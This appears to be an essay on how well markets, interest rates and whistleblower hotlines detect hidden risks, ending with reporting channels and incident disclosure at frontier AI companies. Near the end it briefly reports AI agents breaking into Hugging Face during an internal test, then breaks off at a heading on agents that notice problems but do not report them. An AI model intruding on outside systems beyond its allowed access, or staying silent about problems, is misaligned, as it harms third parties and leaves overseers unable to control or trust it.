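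On Metaculus, a forecasting site where no money is bet, users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so they can change a forecast without finding anyone to bet against. But they have no financial reason to look for errors in the crowd's forecast.

### What it costs to correct a price

Traders will spend time and money on research only if they can recover the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices therefore can't reflect everything traders could find out. If they did, traders could do just as well without research, so nobody would do any. In the paper's model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and trading on the rest earns them just enough to cover the cost of their research.

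Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI incident happens within a year costs 5 cents, and an analyst could discover, by spending $5,000 on research, that the true chance is 20%. Other traders are offering 10,000 contracts at prices between 5 and 20 cents, averaging 12 cents. Buying them all costs $1,200 and brings in $2,000 on average. After a year's lost interest at 4%, the expected profit is $752, far less than the research cost. The analyst would need to buy about 66,500 contracts at the same average price to break even, so the research isn't worth doing for profit. The price stays at 5 cents, and an observer who reads it as the probability of an incident underestimates the risk by a factor of four.

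In sports betting, the missing profit comes from fans who bet for fun. In a market on AI incidents, a sponsor could supply it through an automated market maker. Under a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who raises the price from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and loses b × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] if it doesn't. The sponsor sets b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. To make the correction from 5% to 20% worth $5,000 on average, b has to be about $36,000. The sponsor would then pay the analyst about $50,000 if the incident happened and receive about $6,000 if it didn't.

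Prices can also stay too high because traders do not want to tie up their money. If a one-year contract costs 5 cents and the true chance is 1%, a trader can correct the price by buying the opposite contract for 95 cents, which pays 99 cents on average. The return is 4.2%, barely more than the 4% interest on a safe investment. If the contract lasts five years, the return is about 0.8% a year. Few people will bother unless the site pays interest on the stake. A price of 5 cents in a thin market is therefore compatible with a true chance of 1% or of 20%.

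### Why nobody may take the other side

Even traders who get information for free may find no one to trade with. An engineer at an AI company might offer to buy a thousand contracts at 10 cents. If only people with reason to think the chance is above 10% make such offers, a careful seller will refuse, because accepting would lose money on average.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general version of this result in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They assume that traders are risk-averse, draw the right conclusions from each other's willingness to trade, and start with holdings that no exchange could improve for everybody. If these traders then receive private information, that information alone can never lead them to trade.

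Prices can still change in this theory, because traders infer information from price movements and revise what they would accept. A market without trades could therefore have an accurate price. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so does not explain how that price forms. This matters in a market with few traders, where the displayed price cannot change until somebody posts a new offer.

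Most real markets have traders with other motives, such as enjoying a bet or insuring against a loss. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a total volume of $3.8 billion. During the 2026 Iran war, energy traders and shipping companies had a clear use for the forecasts. But activity is very uneven, with an average volume of about $1.3 million per market and a median of $82,000.

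Unclear rules discourage trading on AI incidents too. Traders in Manifold's market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* discussed whether deaths from AI weapons and self-driving cars would count. Suppose an incident has a 20% chance of happening, and a 60% chance that the judges would count it if it did. A fair price for a $1 contract is 12 cents, and an observer can't tell from that price how much of the doubt is about the incident and how much is about the judges. Sites can also settle similar bets differently. In February 2026, according to Fortune's *Polymarket* news page, Kalshi called a Super Bowl appearance by the singer Cardi B ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on a disputed wager about it.

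Insiders could supply the missing knowledge, but bans on insider trading and confidentiality agreements discourage them. When they do trade, prices can reveal a lot. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the practice as rampant. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading harms other traders but helps people who only want the information. But the insiders' profits come from those other traders, who may leave if they keep losing. An AI company's employee would also gain too little in a thin market to justify risking their job. In the example above, an insider who needed no research could expect to make about $750.

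### The Challenger contractors

Traders with enough money at stake can work out a great deal from little public information. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines how shares in the shuttle's four main contractors traded afterward. By 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange had suspended trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because sell orders had overwhelmed buyers. Thiokol's shares ended the day down 11.9%, while those of Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell 2% to 3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission traced the accident to seals in Thiokol's boosters.

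The blog Information Transfer Economics (2016) offers the simpler explanation that Thiokol had more revenue at stake in the shuttle programme. Maloney and Mulherin had considered this, and estimate that it would explain a fall of about 4.5%, since NASA accounted for 18% of Thiokol's sales and 9% to 12% of the other three contractors'. Thiokol's $200 million loss in market value was also close to their rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost it. Still, this is one famous case, and a random guess among the four contractors would have been right a quarter of the time.

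Nobody knows how the information reached the market. The researchers found no reported trades by Thiokol insiders that day, although engineers and junior managers did not have to report theirs. Even if everyone who sold Thiokol shares before the suspension knew about the seals, they avoided only about $114,000 in losses in total.

Thiokol's share price did not fall before the explosion, even though NASA and Thiokol had known about problems with the seals for at least a year and Thiokol engineers had recommended a delay on the morning of the launch. The market helped to identify the culprit once everyone knew about the disaster, but the lack of an earlier fall was no evidence that the shuttle was safe.

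### Markets inside companies

A company can run a prediction market for its own staff to reach people who know about a problem early. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) found that such markets beat experts' forecasts at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company. The largest improvement was a 25% reduction in mean squared error, which makes a typical error about 13% smaller. In the working version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) attribute this figure to Ford's weekly sales forecasts. The improvement has a p-value of 0.104, which is above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

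The markets worked with small rewards and, in one case, few traders. Google's prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. The materials company, identified in the working version as Koch Industries, offered no money but publicised its best traders. Of the 58 people it invited, 57 took part, and they averaged 220 trades each. A small market can evidently do well if its members know the subject and trade often.

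Some of these markets did bring out bad news. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the firm had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post, and that the staff's bets had predicted it. But Google's markets were too optimistic overall, and with the same bias, a low price for an accident could understate the risk. Members of a project team and their friends made 10% of trades, and were more likely than others to take the optimistic side. The bias shrank as traders gained experience. Google also left out some projects because the information was too sensitive to share widely, and it might well leave out a serious safety failure for the same reason.

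Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports Hanson's comment that the companies later discontinued their markets. Good forecasts were evidently not enough to keep the markets running.

### Bets that pay nobody

A contract on human extinction is worth nothing to a buyer, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect. The same problem distorts prices on broader questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone, a 10% chance of one that people survive, and an 80% chance of neither. Traders care only about the futures in which they can spend their winnings. A contract that pays $1 if there is an AI disaster therefore sells for about 11% (10/90) of the price of a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, even though the chance of a disaster is 20%.

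A bond's own price can reflect the extinction risk that this comparison misses. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore examine what long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates imply about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die before they can spend the money. Either expectation reduces the supply of loans, so interest rates rise.

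The standard formula for the real interest rate is r = ρ + σg, where ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and g is expected growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues put one set of AI forecasts into a fuller version of this model, with a 2% to 4% chance of transformative AI each year and a 15% chance that it would cause extinction if it came. The model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no prospect of such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors expected neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe soon. A high rate would not have shown whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe, since changing the chance of extinction from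 0% to 100% moved the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Critics doubt that investors have considered transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that if interest rates were about three percentage points too low, betting against US government bonds alone could earn around $1 trillion, and investors rarely leave so much money unclaimed. That bet fails if AI kills everyone before rates rise. Chow and colleagues answer that this would require a very sudden catastrophe that markets fail to anticipate, and that people who expected one would still benefit from borrowing to spend now. But a person can borrow only so much, so the few who expect a catastrophe may have little effect on rates.

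Other objections concern which way rates would move. Nicholas Decker argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that if AI makes future goods much better, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later, so people may save more. Unequal gains could also matter if most people expect no share of the boom. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit the whole economy.

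The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that give opposite results for how AI affects interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save to secure a larger share of future AI labour, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

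*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that average yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. But good news about AI could also lower yields by shifting wealth towards people who save more, or by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer.

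The size of the effect is a reason for caution. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calculates from an earlier version of the study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%. If the falls are real, investors respond to news about AI. But economists disagree about whether a growing danger would raise or lower interest rates, so low rates are weak evidence that investors see no danger.

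## Corporate whistleblower hotlines

A whistleblower hotline is a phone number, web form or email address for reporting misconduct, usually with the option to stay anonymous. Employees can use it without risking money or finding someone to trade with. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to let staff raise accounting concerns anonymously. Courts can also greatly reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, including a hotline, at the time of the offence. Companies therefore have good reasons to have a hotline even if nobody uses it.

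### From call to closed case

Employees usually find the hotline's number or web link in the company's code of conduct. An outside contractor runs the phone line at more than 90% of the large US companies examined in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018). The operator types up the report, reads it back, and may give the caller a PIN for collecting replies. The report then goes to the relevant department, such as legal, internal audit or human resources (HR). An investigator there asks further questions, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and closes the case. The person who made the report often never learns the outcome.

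A report can be lost at each handover. When Soltes phoned in reports, operators varied widely in how accurately they recorded them, and one company's line cut off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. Two companies sent a question about possible accounting manipulation to local HR managers. Triage staff may also discount second-hand reports, although Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found these more useful than first-hand ones for preventing lawsuits and fines. People tend to report minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat, first-hand, while suspicions that a colleague is embezzling are more often reported second-hand.

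A report can reach the right department and still not be properly investigated. Staff at ADT, a security systems company, called the hotline more than seven times over two years about what turned out to be a single theft scheme. Nobody investigated properly, and the company lost over $100,000. Its forensic audit manager, quoted by Soltes, thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Employees also learn to keep quiet when they see colleagues sued after reporting misconduct. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* reports that the medical company MiMedx sued two employees who had reported improper accounting, and that a later internal investigation found misconduct.

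*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) notes that 83% of the people who used the SEC's whistleblower line had already raised their concern inside the company. This group is not typical, because employees whose companies dealt with the problem had less reason to go to the SEC. But the figure shows that a company can receive serious allegations without resolving them.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months. If the chance of exposure were the same every month, a hotline would expose only about 12% of these frauds in their first three months and 39% in their first year. Three months without a report is therefore only weak evidence that no fraud began at the start of that period.

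### Testing hotlines with planted questions

Soltes ran what amounts to a known-problem test on real hotlines, using a random sample of 250 companies from two indices of large and medium-sized US firms. In the first stage, Soltes checked whether the lines worked by phoning each number to ask whether it took anonymous reports and by following each web link. Soltes could not test 19 companies because they kept their contact details behind a staff login or similar barrier. Overall, 20% of companies had at least one obstacle to reporting.

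Some phone lines were dead, some emails bounced, and some web links led to the company's home page. At one company, the employee who answered said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from accounts that identified the sender.

In the second stage, Soltes sent four questions to each company through its web form or email address over two months. The questions described a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school, a department that was holding back invoices, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave work to staff who drank with the client. Each message asked what to do, because companies rarely tell people how they resolved an ordinary report. More than 90% of companies replied promptly. Companies closed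 or ignored 7.5% of the questions about invoices and about 11% of those about the rally and the drinking.

Companies that replied promptly did not always reply carefully. When asked about the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without requesting more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One company that answered no said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited the arrangement. Some companies called the delayed invoices a form of financial fraud, while others considered them ordinary cash-flow management.

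If every obstacle stopped a report and every unanswered report was lost, about 72% of reports would get through (0.8 × 0.9). A determined employee would do better, since someone who finds the website broken can try the phone. But the test began with a person who had already decided to report. If staff noticed and reported only a third of serious problems, the detection rate would be at most 24%, and poor investigations would lower it further. Soltes could not test the investigations, because the university's lawyers worried about liability and the questions had to be too vague for a company to investigate. The sample also left out small companies, which are less likely to have a compliance department.

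Surprisingly, obstacles were more common at companies whose finances suggested strong internal controls. Soltes suggests that fewer people may try to use the hotline at such companies. If so, a fault could last for years because nobody runs into it. Soltes also suspects that many lines worked when they were set up and then deteriorated, so companies would need to repeat the test regularly. By contrast, the 13% of companies that discouraged anonymous reports had weaker predicted controls and more recent violations.

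Auditors do not normally test whistleblower hotlines when they review a company's controls, and regulators have not usually tested them either. According to Audit Analytics, only 244 SEC-registered companies disclosed a missing or inadequate hotline or whistleblower policy as a serious weakness between 2008 and mid-2019. Soltes proposes that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide whether to give the company credit for having one.

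### A year with no reports

When critics accused 21st Century Fox of ignoring misconduct by one of its television hosts, the company replied that nobody had ever reported misconduct on its hotline. According to Soltes, people familiar with the company said there had been no discussion of a hotline. Fox answered that the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that the company had only recently begun to "highlight" it to staff.

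Many executive teams have a "goal" of zero reports, which they can reach by not telling staff about the hotline, according to *Research*, an article from NAVEX, the largest hotline provider. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns that such systems can make a company look compliant even when misconduct is common.

A company needs to know how many reports a working hotline would receive before it can judge whether zero reports is plausible. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with 77 million employees. The median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees. NAVEX is a vendor reporting on its own customers, and it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that a busy hotline is working well.

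At about 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, a firm of 1,000 people should expect 15 reports annually. If reports are independent, the Poisson model gives the probability of a year with none as e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Taken at face value, this makes a year without reports almost proof that the channel is broken, whether because the link is dead, staff have never heard of it, or they are afraid to use it.

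The middle 80% of organisations in NAVEX's data received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, and a firm near the bottom of that range could have a quiet year by chance.

| Usual reports per 100 employees | Expected reports a year at a firm of 1,000 | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

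Suppose one working hotline in ten belongs to a firm that usually gets three reports a year, and the rest belong to firms that usually get 15. The chance that a randomly chosen working hotline gets no reports in a year is then about 1 in 200, roughly 16,000 times the figure from the simple calculation. Almost all of that chance comes from the low-reporting firms.

A year with no reports would still be strong evidence of a fault. If one hotline in twenty is completely broken, such a year raises the probability that this one is broken from 5% to 91%. If the firm is known to get only about three reports in a normal year, the probability rises only to 51%. A firm's own history is therefore a better guide than the benchmark, if the hotline worked in earlier years.

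Reports also arrive in clusters, since one bad manager may prompt several people to call. If 15 reports typically come from five separate incidents, a firm with the usual rate still has about a 1 in 150 chance of a year with no reports.

A company's reporting rate also depends on what it counts. Some of NAVEX's customers log only calls and web forms, while others add concerns that staff raised in person or by email. The median was 1.06 reports per 100 employees for the first group and 2.36 for the second. At the median rate, a firm with 1,000 employees that counts only calls and web forms would expect about 11 reports a year. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of it receiving none in a year is about 1 in 40,000.

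The benchmark's largest gap is that NAVEX includes only organisations with at least ten reports in the year. A firm of 1,000 appears in the data only if it received at least one report per 100 employees, so the data can't show how many healthy firms of that size receive none. The true share could be well above the 1 in 200 assumed here, for instance if staff at small firms raise concerns directly with the owner. A test call would show whether the hotline is connected, and a staff survey could show whether people know about it and trust it.

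### Do more reports mean fewer problems?

Most hotlines receive some reports, so companies more often have to interpret a low count than a count of zero. The main evidence comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX gave them data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, without names or the text of the complaints. They considered a system more actively used if it received more reports, the reports contained more information, and managers reviewed them more often. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

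CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* reports figures from an earlier version of the paper, dated 2018. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower total settlements over the next year, and with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. The abstract of the published paper reports results in the same direction and adds fines, but gives no percentages. It also refers only to the volume of reports, whereas the 2018 figures use the broader measure and a smaller sample of just over 900 companies. The percentages are therefore best treated as estimates from a draft. They had already shifted slightly, since Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes 3.8% and 9.1% for the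 first year.

Stubben and Welch think reports help managers fix problems before anyone sues. Another plausible explanation is that well-run companies have both busy hotlines and few lawsuits. Companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, according to a draft that Pelletier (2019) quotes in *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Such companies would probably attract more lawsuits regardless of their hotlines. Causation could also run in the other direction, since a company that expects to be sued may discourage written complaints that lawyers could later demand to see.

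The study controls for industry, year and other measurable traits, but it can't fully control for traits such as the honesty of senior managers. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch raised the question of causation, cited these controls in response, and mentioned experiments using differences in regulation between countries as future work. A company could run a cleaner test by advertising its hotline at randomly chosen sites and comparing later fines and lawsuits with those at the other sites.

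Companies with more misconduct should, other things being equal, have both more hotline reports and more lawsuits. The study found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, despite this likely bias in the opposite direction. Differences in how willing staff are to report, and in how well companies are run, seem to outweigh differences in how much misconduct there is.

The cause matters more to a company deciding whether to promote its hotline than to someone interpreting a low count, because few reports go with more legal trouble under either explanation. The link is weak. On the draft's three-year figure, a company one standard deviation below average in hotline use would have about 7% more pending lawsuits than average. A low count is therefore at most a weak warning sign, but these results don't support treating it as a sign of health.

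The total number of reports also doesn't show what they are about. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% concerned HR matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. At that rate, a firm with 15 reports a year would receive an accounting report about once a decade, or once every three years at the 2.3% share in NAVEX's 2025 data. A steady flow of HR complaints is therefore weak evidence that a finance clerk would use the line to report the chief financial officer. The share of accounting reports fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered rewards to people who took such information to the SEC, so some of the best-informed employees may have gone there instead.

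### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

None of this gives the detection rate for serious fraud, because nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. After the accounting scandal at Enron, an Andersen client, broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, investors betting against the clients' shares, and journalists all had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed.

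The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it multiplied by the detection rate. Normally, only the share caught is visible. If 5% of companies are caught, perhaps 5% are guilty and all of them are caught, or 50% are guilty and one in ten of those is caught. If two groups of companies have the same share of fraud but one is under much closer scrutiny, dividing the share caught in the normal group by the share caught in the other cancels the unknown share of fraud and gives the ratio of the two detection rates. If the closer scrutiny exposes all fraud, that ratio is the normal detection rate.

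The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies did not know the scrutiny was coming, so it could not have deterred them, and a difference in the number caught should reflect detection.

Their clearest result concerns restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The reported totals and ratio imply that 51 Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 other companies (4.9%) had to restate their accounts to correct more than clerical errors. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a normal detection rate of 34%. The rate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for a broader set of securities frauds, and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action. Dyck and colleagues combine the results for restatements and auditor-exposed frauds,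 where the new auditors' scrutiny should have mattered most, into a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or likely misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. They then repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The later result also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, there would have been fewer left to find among Andersen's clients later.

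The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which would make the 33% estimate too high. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. The estimate could also be too low, because a nervous new auditor may have demanded restatements over matters of judgement that another auditor would have accepted. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud avoids some of this problem but rests on only 21 cases. The "frauds" are mostly allegations that companies settled before any court ruled on whether they had intended to deceive.

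Even so, 33% is low for accounting misconduct at large listed companies, because outside auditors check their accounts every year. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of these companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If a third of those are caught, there is still a 6.9% chance that a company with no allegation against it is committing fraud.

A company, including an AI developer with its own staff hotline, could estimate how much serious misconduct its hotline catches by investigating some departments at random. Suppose it has 500 departments, investigates 50 thoroughly and finds serious misconduct in six, or 12%. Over the same period, hotline reports expose serious misconduct in 18 of the other 450, or 4%. The hotline's detection rate is then about a third, or less if the investigators missed anything. Random selection avoids systematic differences between the two groups,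 but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 80%. The company would need to investigate several times as many departments to get a useful estimate.

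## Reporting by AI company staff and by AI agents

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have set up hotlines like those at other large firms. Staff can also report safety concerns to public authorities in California or the European Union. These companies increasingly run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in groups, so an agent may be the first to detect a problem.

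### Where staff can report

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for an internal reporting line. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company insiders.

| Channel | Who it is for | What it covers | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
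| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Anonymity, company ban on retaliation |
| Anthropic's noncompliance line | Staff, and apparently research partners | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymity, company ban on retaliation |
| California Attorney General's hotline | Workers at AI companies, among others | Breaches of the state's AI law, potentially catastrophic safety issues | Legal, mainly for staff who handle critical safety risks |
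| European AI Office's online tool | People who know of a suspected breach | The EU AI Act | Anonymity, legal protection since August 2026 |

The published company rules mention no reward for reporting.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If someone credibly alleges misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. If someone raises a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but the policy says this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI makes this distinction because safety questions need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. It prefers staff to raise safety concerns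 in ordinary discussion first, so a quiet Integrity Line is weak evidence that they have none.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its public commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a possible breach. Staff can choose who receives a report, but if it concerns the officer in charge of the policy, a board member must also receive it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. The reporting channel does not cover dangers that break none of the commitments. For other concerns, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

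The expert report *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections. California then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to AIWI's summary, the law requires companies to offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, brief officers and directors quarterly, and remind staff of their rights annually. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy provides the anonymous channel but does not explicitly promise the other three, although the company may do them in practice.

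New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These deadlines apply to the company, which can report only incidents that its staff or monitors have noticed and passed on.

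The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, launched its anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. According to OpenAI's policy, EU whistleblower law also protects former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, but people who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances.

### What a published count would show

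Companies have published very little about how much staff use these lines. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (December 2025) noted that Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish usage and outcome reports if it chose to. Anthropic had informally shared some information about usage during a review with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Its policy promises the board quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing figures.

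Outside rankings have not supplied the missing figures. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which the institute sends to AI companies before experts grade the companies, includes 16 questions about whistleblowing, on matters such as anonymity, deadlines and retaliation, but none about the number of reports received. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, which should provide the first official figures.

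What a count of zero means depends on how many reports the line would normally receive. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and receives reports at the median rate in NAVEX's hotline data, 1.65 per 100 employees. It would expect about 82 reports a year, so a year with none would almost certainly mean the hotline was broken or unknown to staff. But if serious safety concerns were as rare as accounting concerns in the same data, at 2.3% of reports, the company would expect only about two a year. Even a working line would then receive none in about 15% of years and 62% of quarters. A zero on a line as narrow as Anthropic's would therefore be weak evidence of either safety or a fault.

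To interpret a count, a reader also needs to know how many people could have used the line and what the company treats as a report. AIWI recommends that companies track the share of anonymous reports, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers are with the process. A rising share of anonymous reports, for instance, might mean that staff are losing trust. None of these figures measures how many people noticed a problem and said nothing.

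A company that does not want to publish such details could show them to an outside reviewer. METR already works this way in a related area. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR received unredacted documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

### Whether staff are willing to report

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. Before the Vox report, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI could not have known that many had a financial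 reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements, and said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Under its current policy, no such clause may prevent former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Allowing disclosure helps outsiders because they can give less weight to the silence of people who say they have signed one.

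OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the company for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January 2026 version makes the Compliance team responsible instead. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI still sees no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no way for a whistleblower to appeal.

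Better rules help only if staff know and trust them. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from AIWI's campaign, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of those interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually distrustful, so we can't tell from these interviews how common such views are. AIWI has since designed a survey of frontier AI staff with Coventry University. It covers awareness of concerns and barriers to speaking up, and includes questions that only real insiders should be able to answer. If it measures how many people saw a serious problem and how many reported it, it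 could give a first estimate of the reporting rate.

Staff who do speak up usually report inside the company first. Three-quarters of the recipients of SEC whistleblower awards did so, according to the campaign post, and AIWI found the same in all six AI cases where the whistleblower's name is public. All six people then went outside the company, and each case led to some change there. But these people became known because they went outside, so their cases can't show how often internal reports work or how often people give up after making one.

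Insiders also have reasons to avoid internal reporting channels. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as the rest. But the two figures describe different groups, and an employer can hardly punish someone for an anonymous tip to a regulator that it never learns about. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only to their employer.

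Financial rewards can also lead employees to report outside the company. The US Department of Justice pays awards for information about certain corporate crimes, but only for information it does not already have. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that employees are therefore more likely to go to the department without telling their employer first. An AI company's internal reporting line could then receive fewer reports, just as Dodd-Frank's rewards may have reduced internal reports about accounting.

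### Incidents that nobody has to report

A company can lawfully stay silent about some incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of an unreleased model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU AI Act. Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market.

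Küsters considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. If half of all serious incidents happened at that stage, the scheme's detection rate would be only 50%, even if companies reported every incident they had to.

The public learned about the July intrusion because the two companies chose to disclose it. Küsters wants the European Commission to clarify how companies should report such incidents, and points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

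### AI agents that notice but do not report

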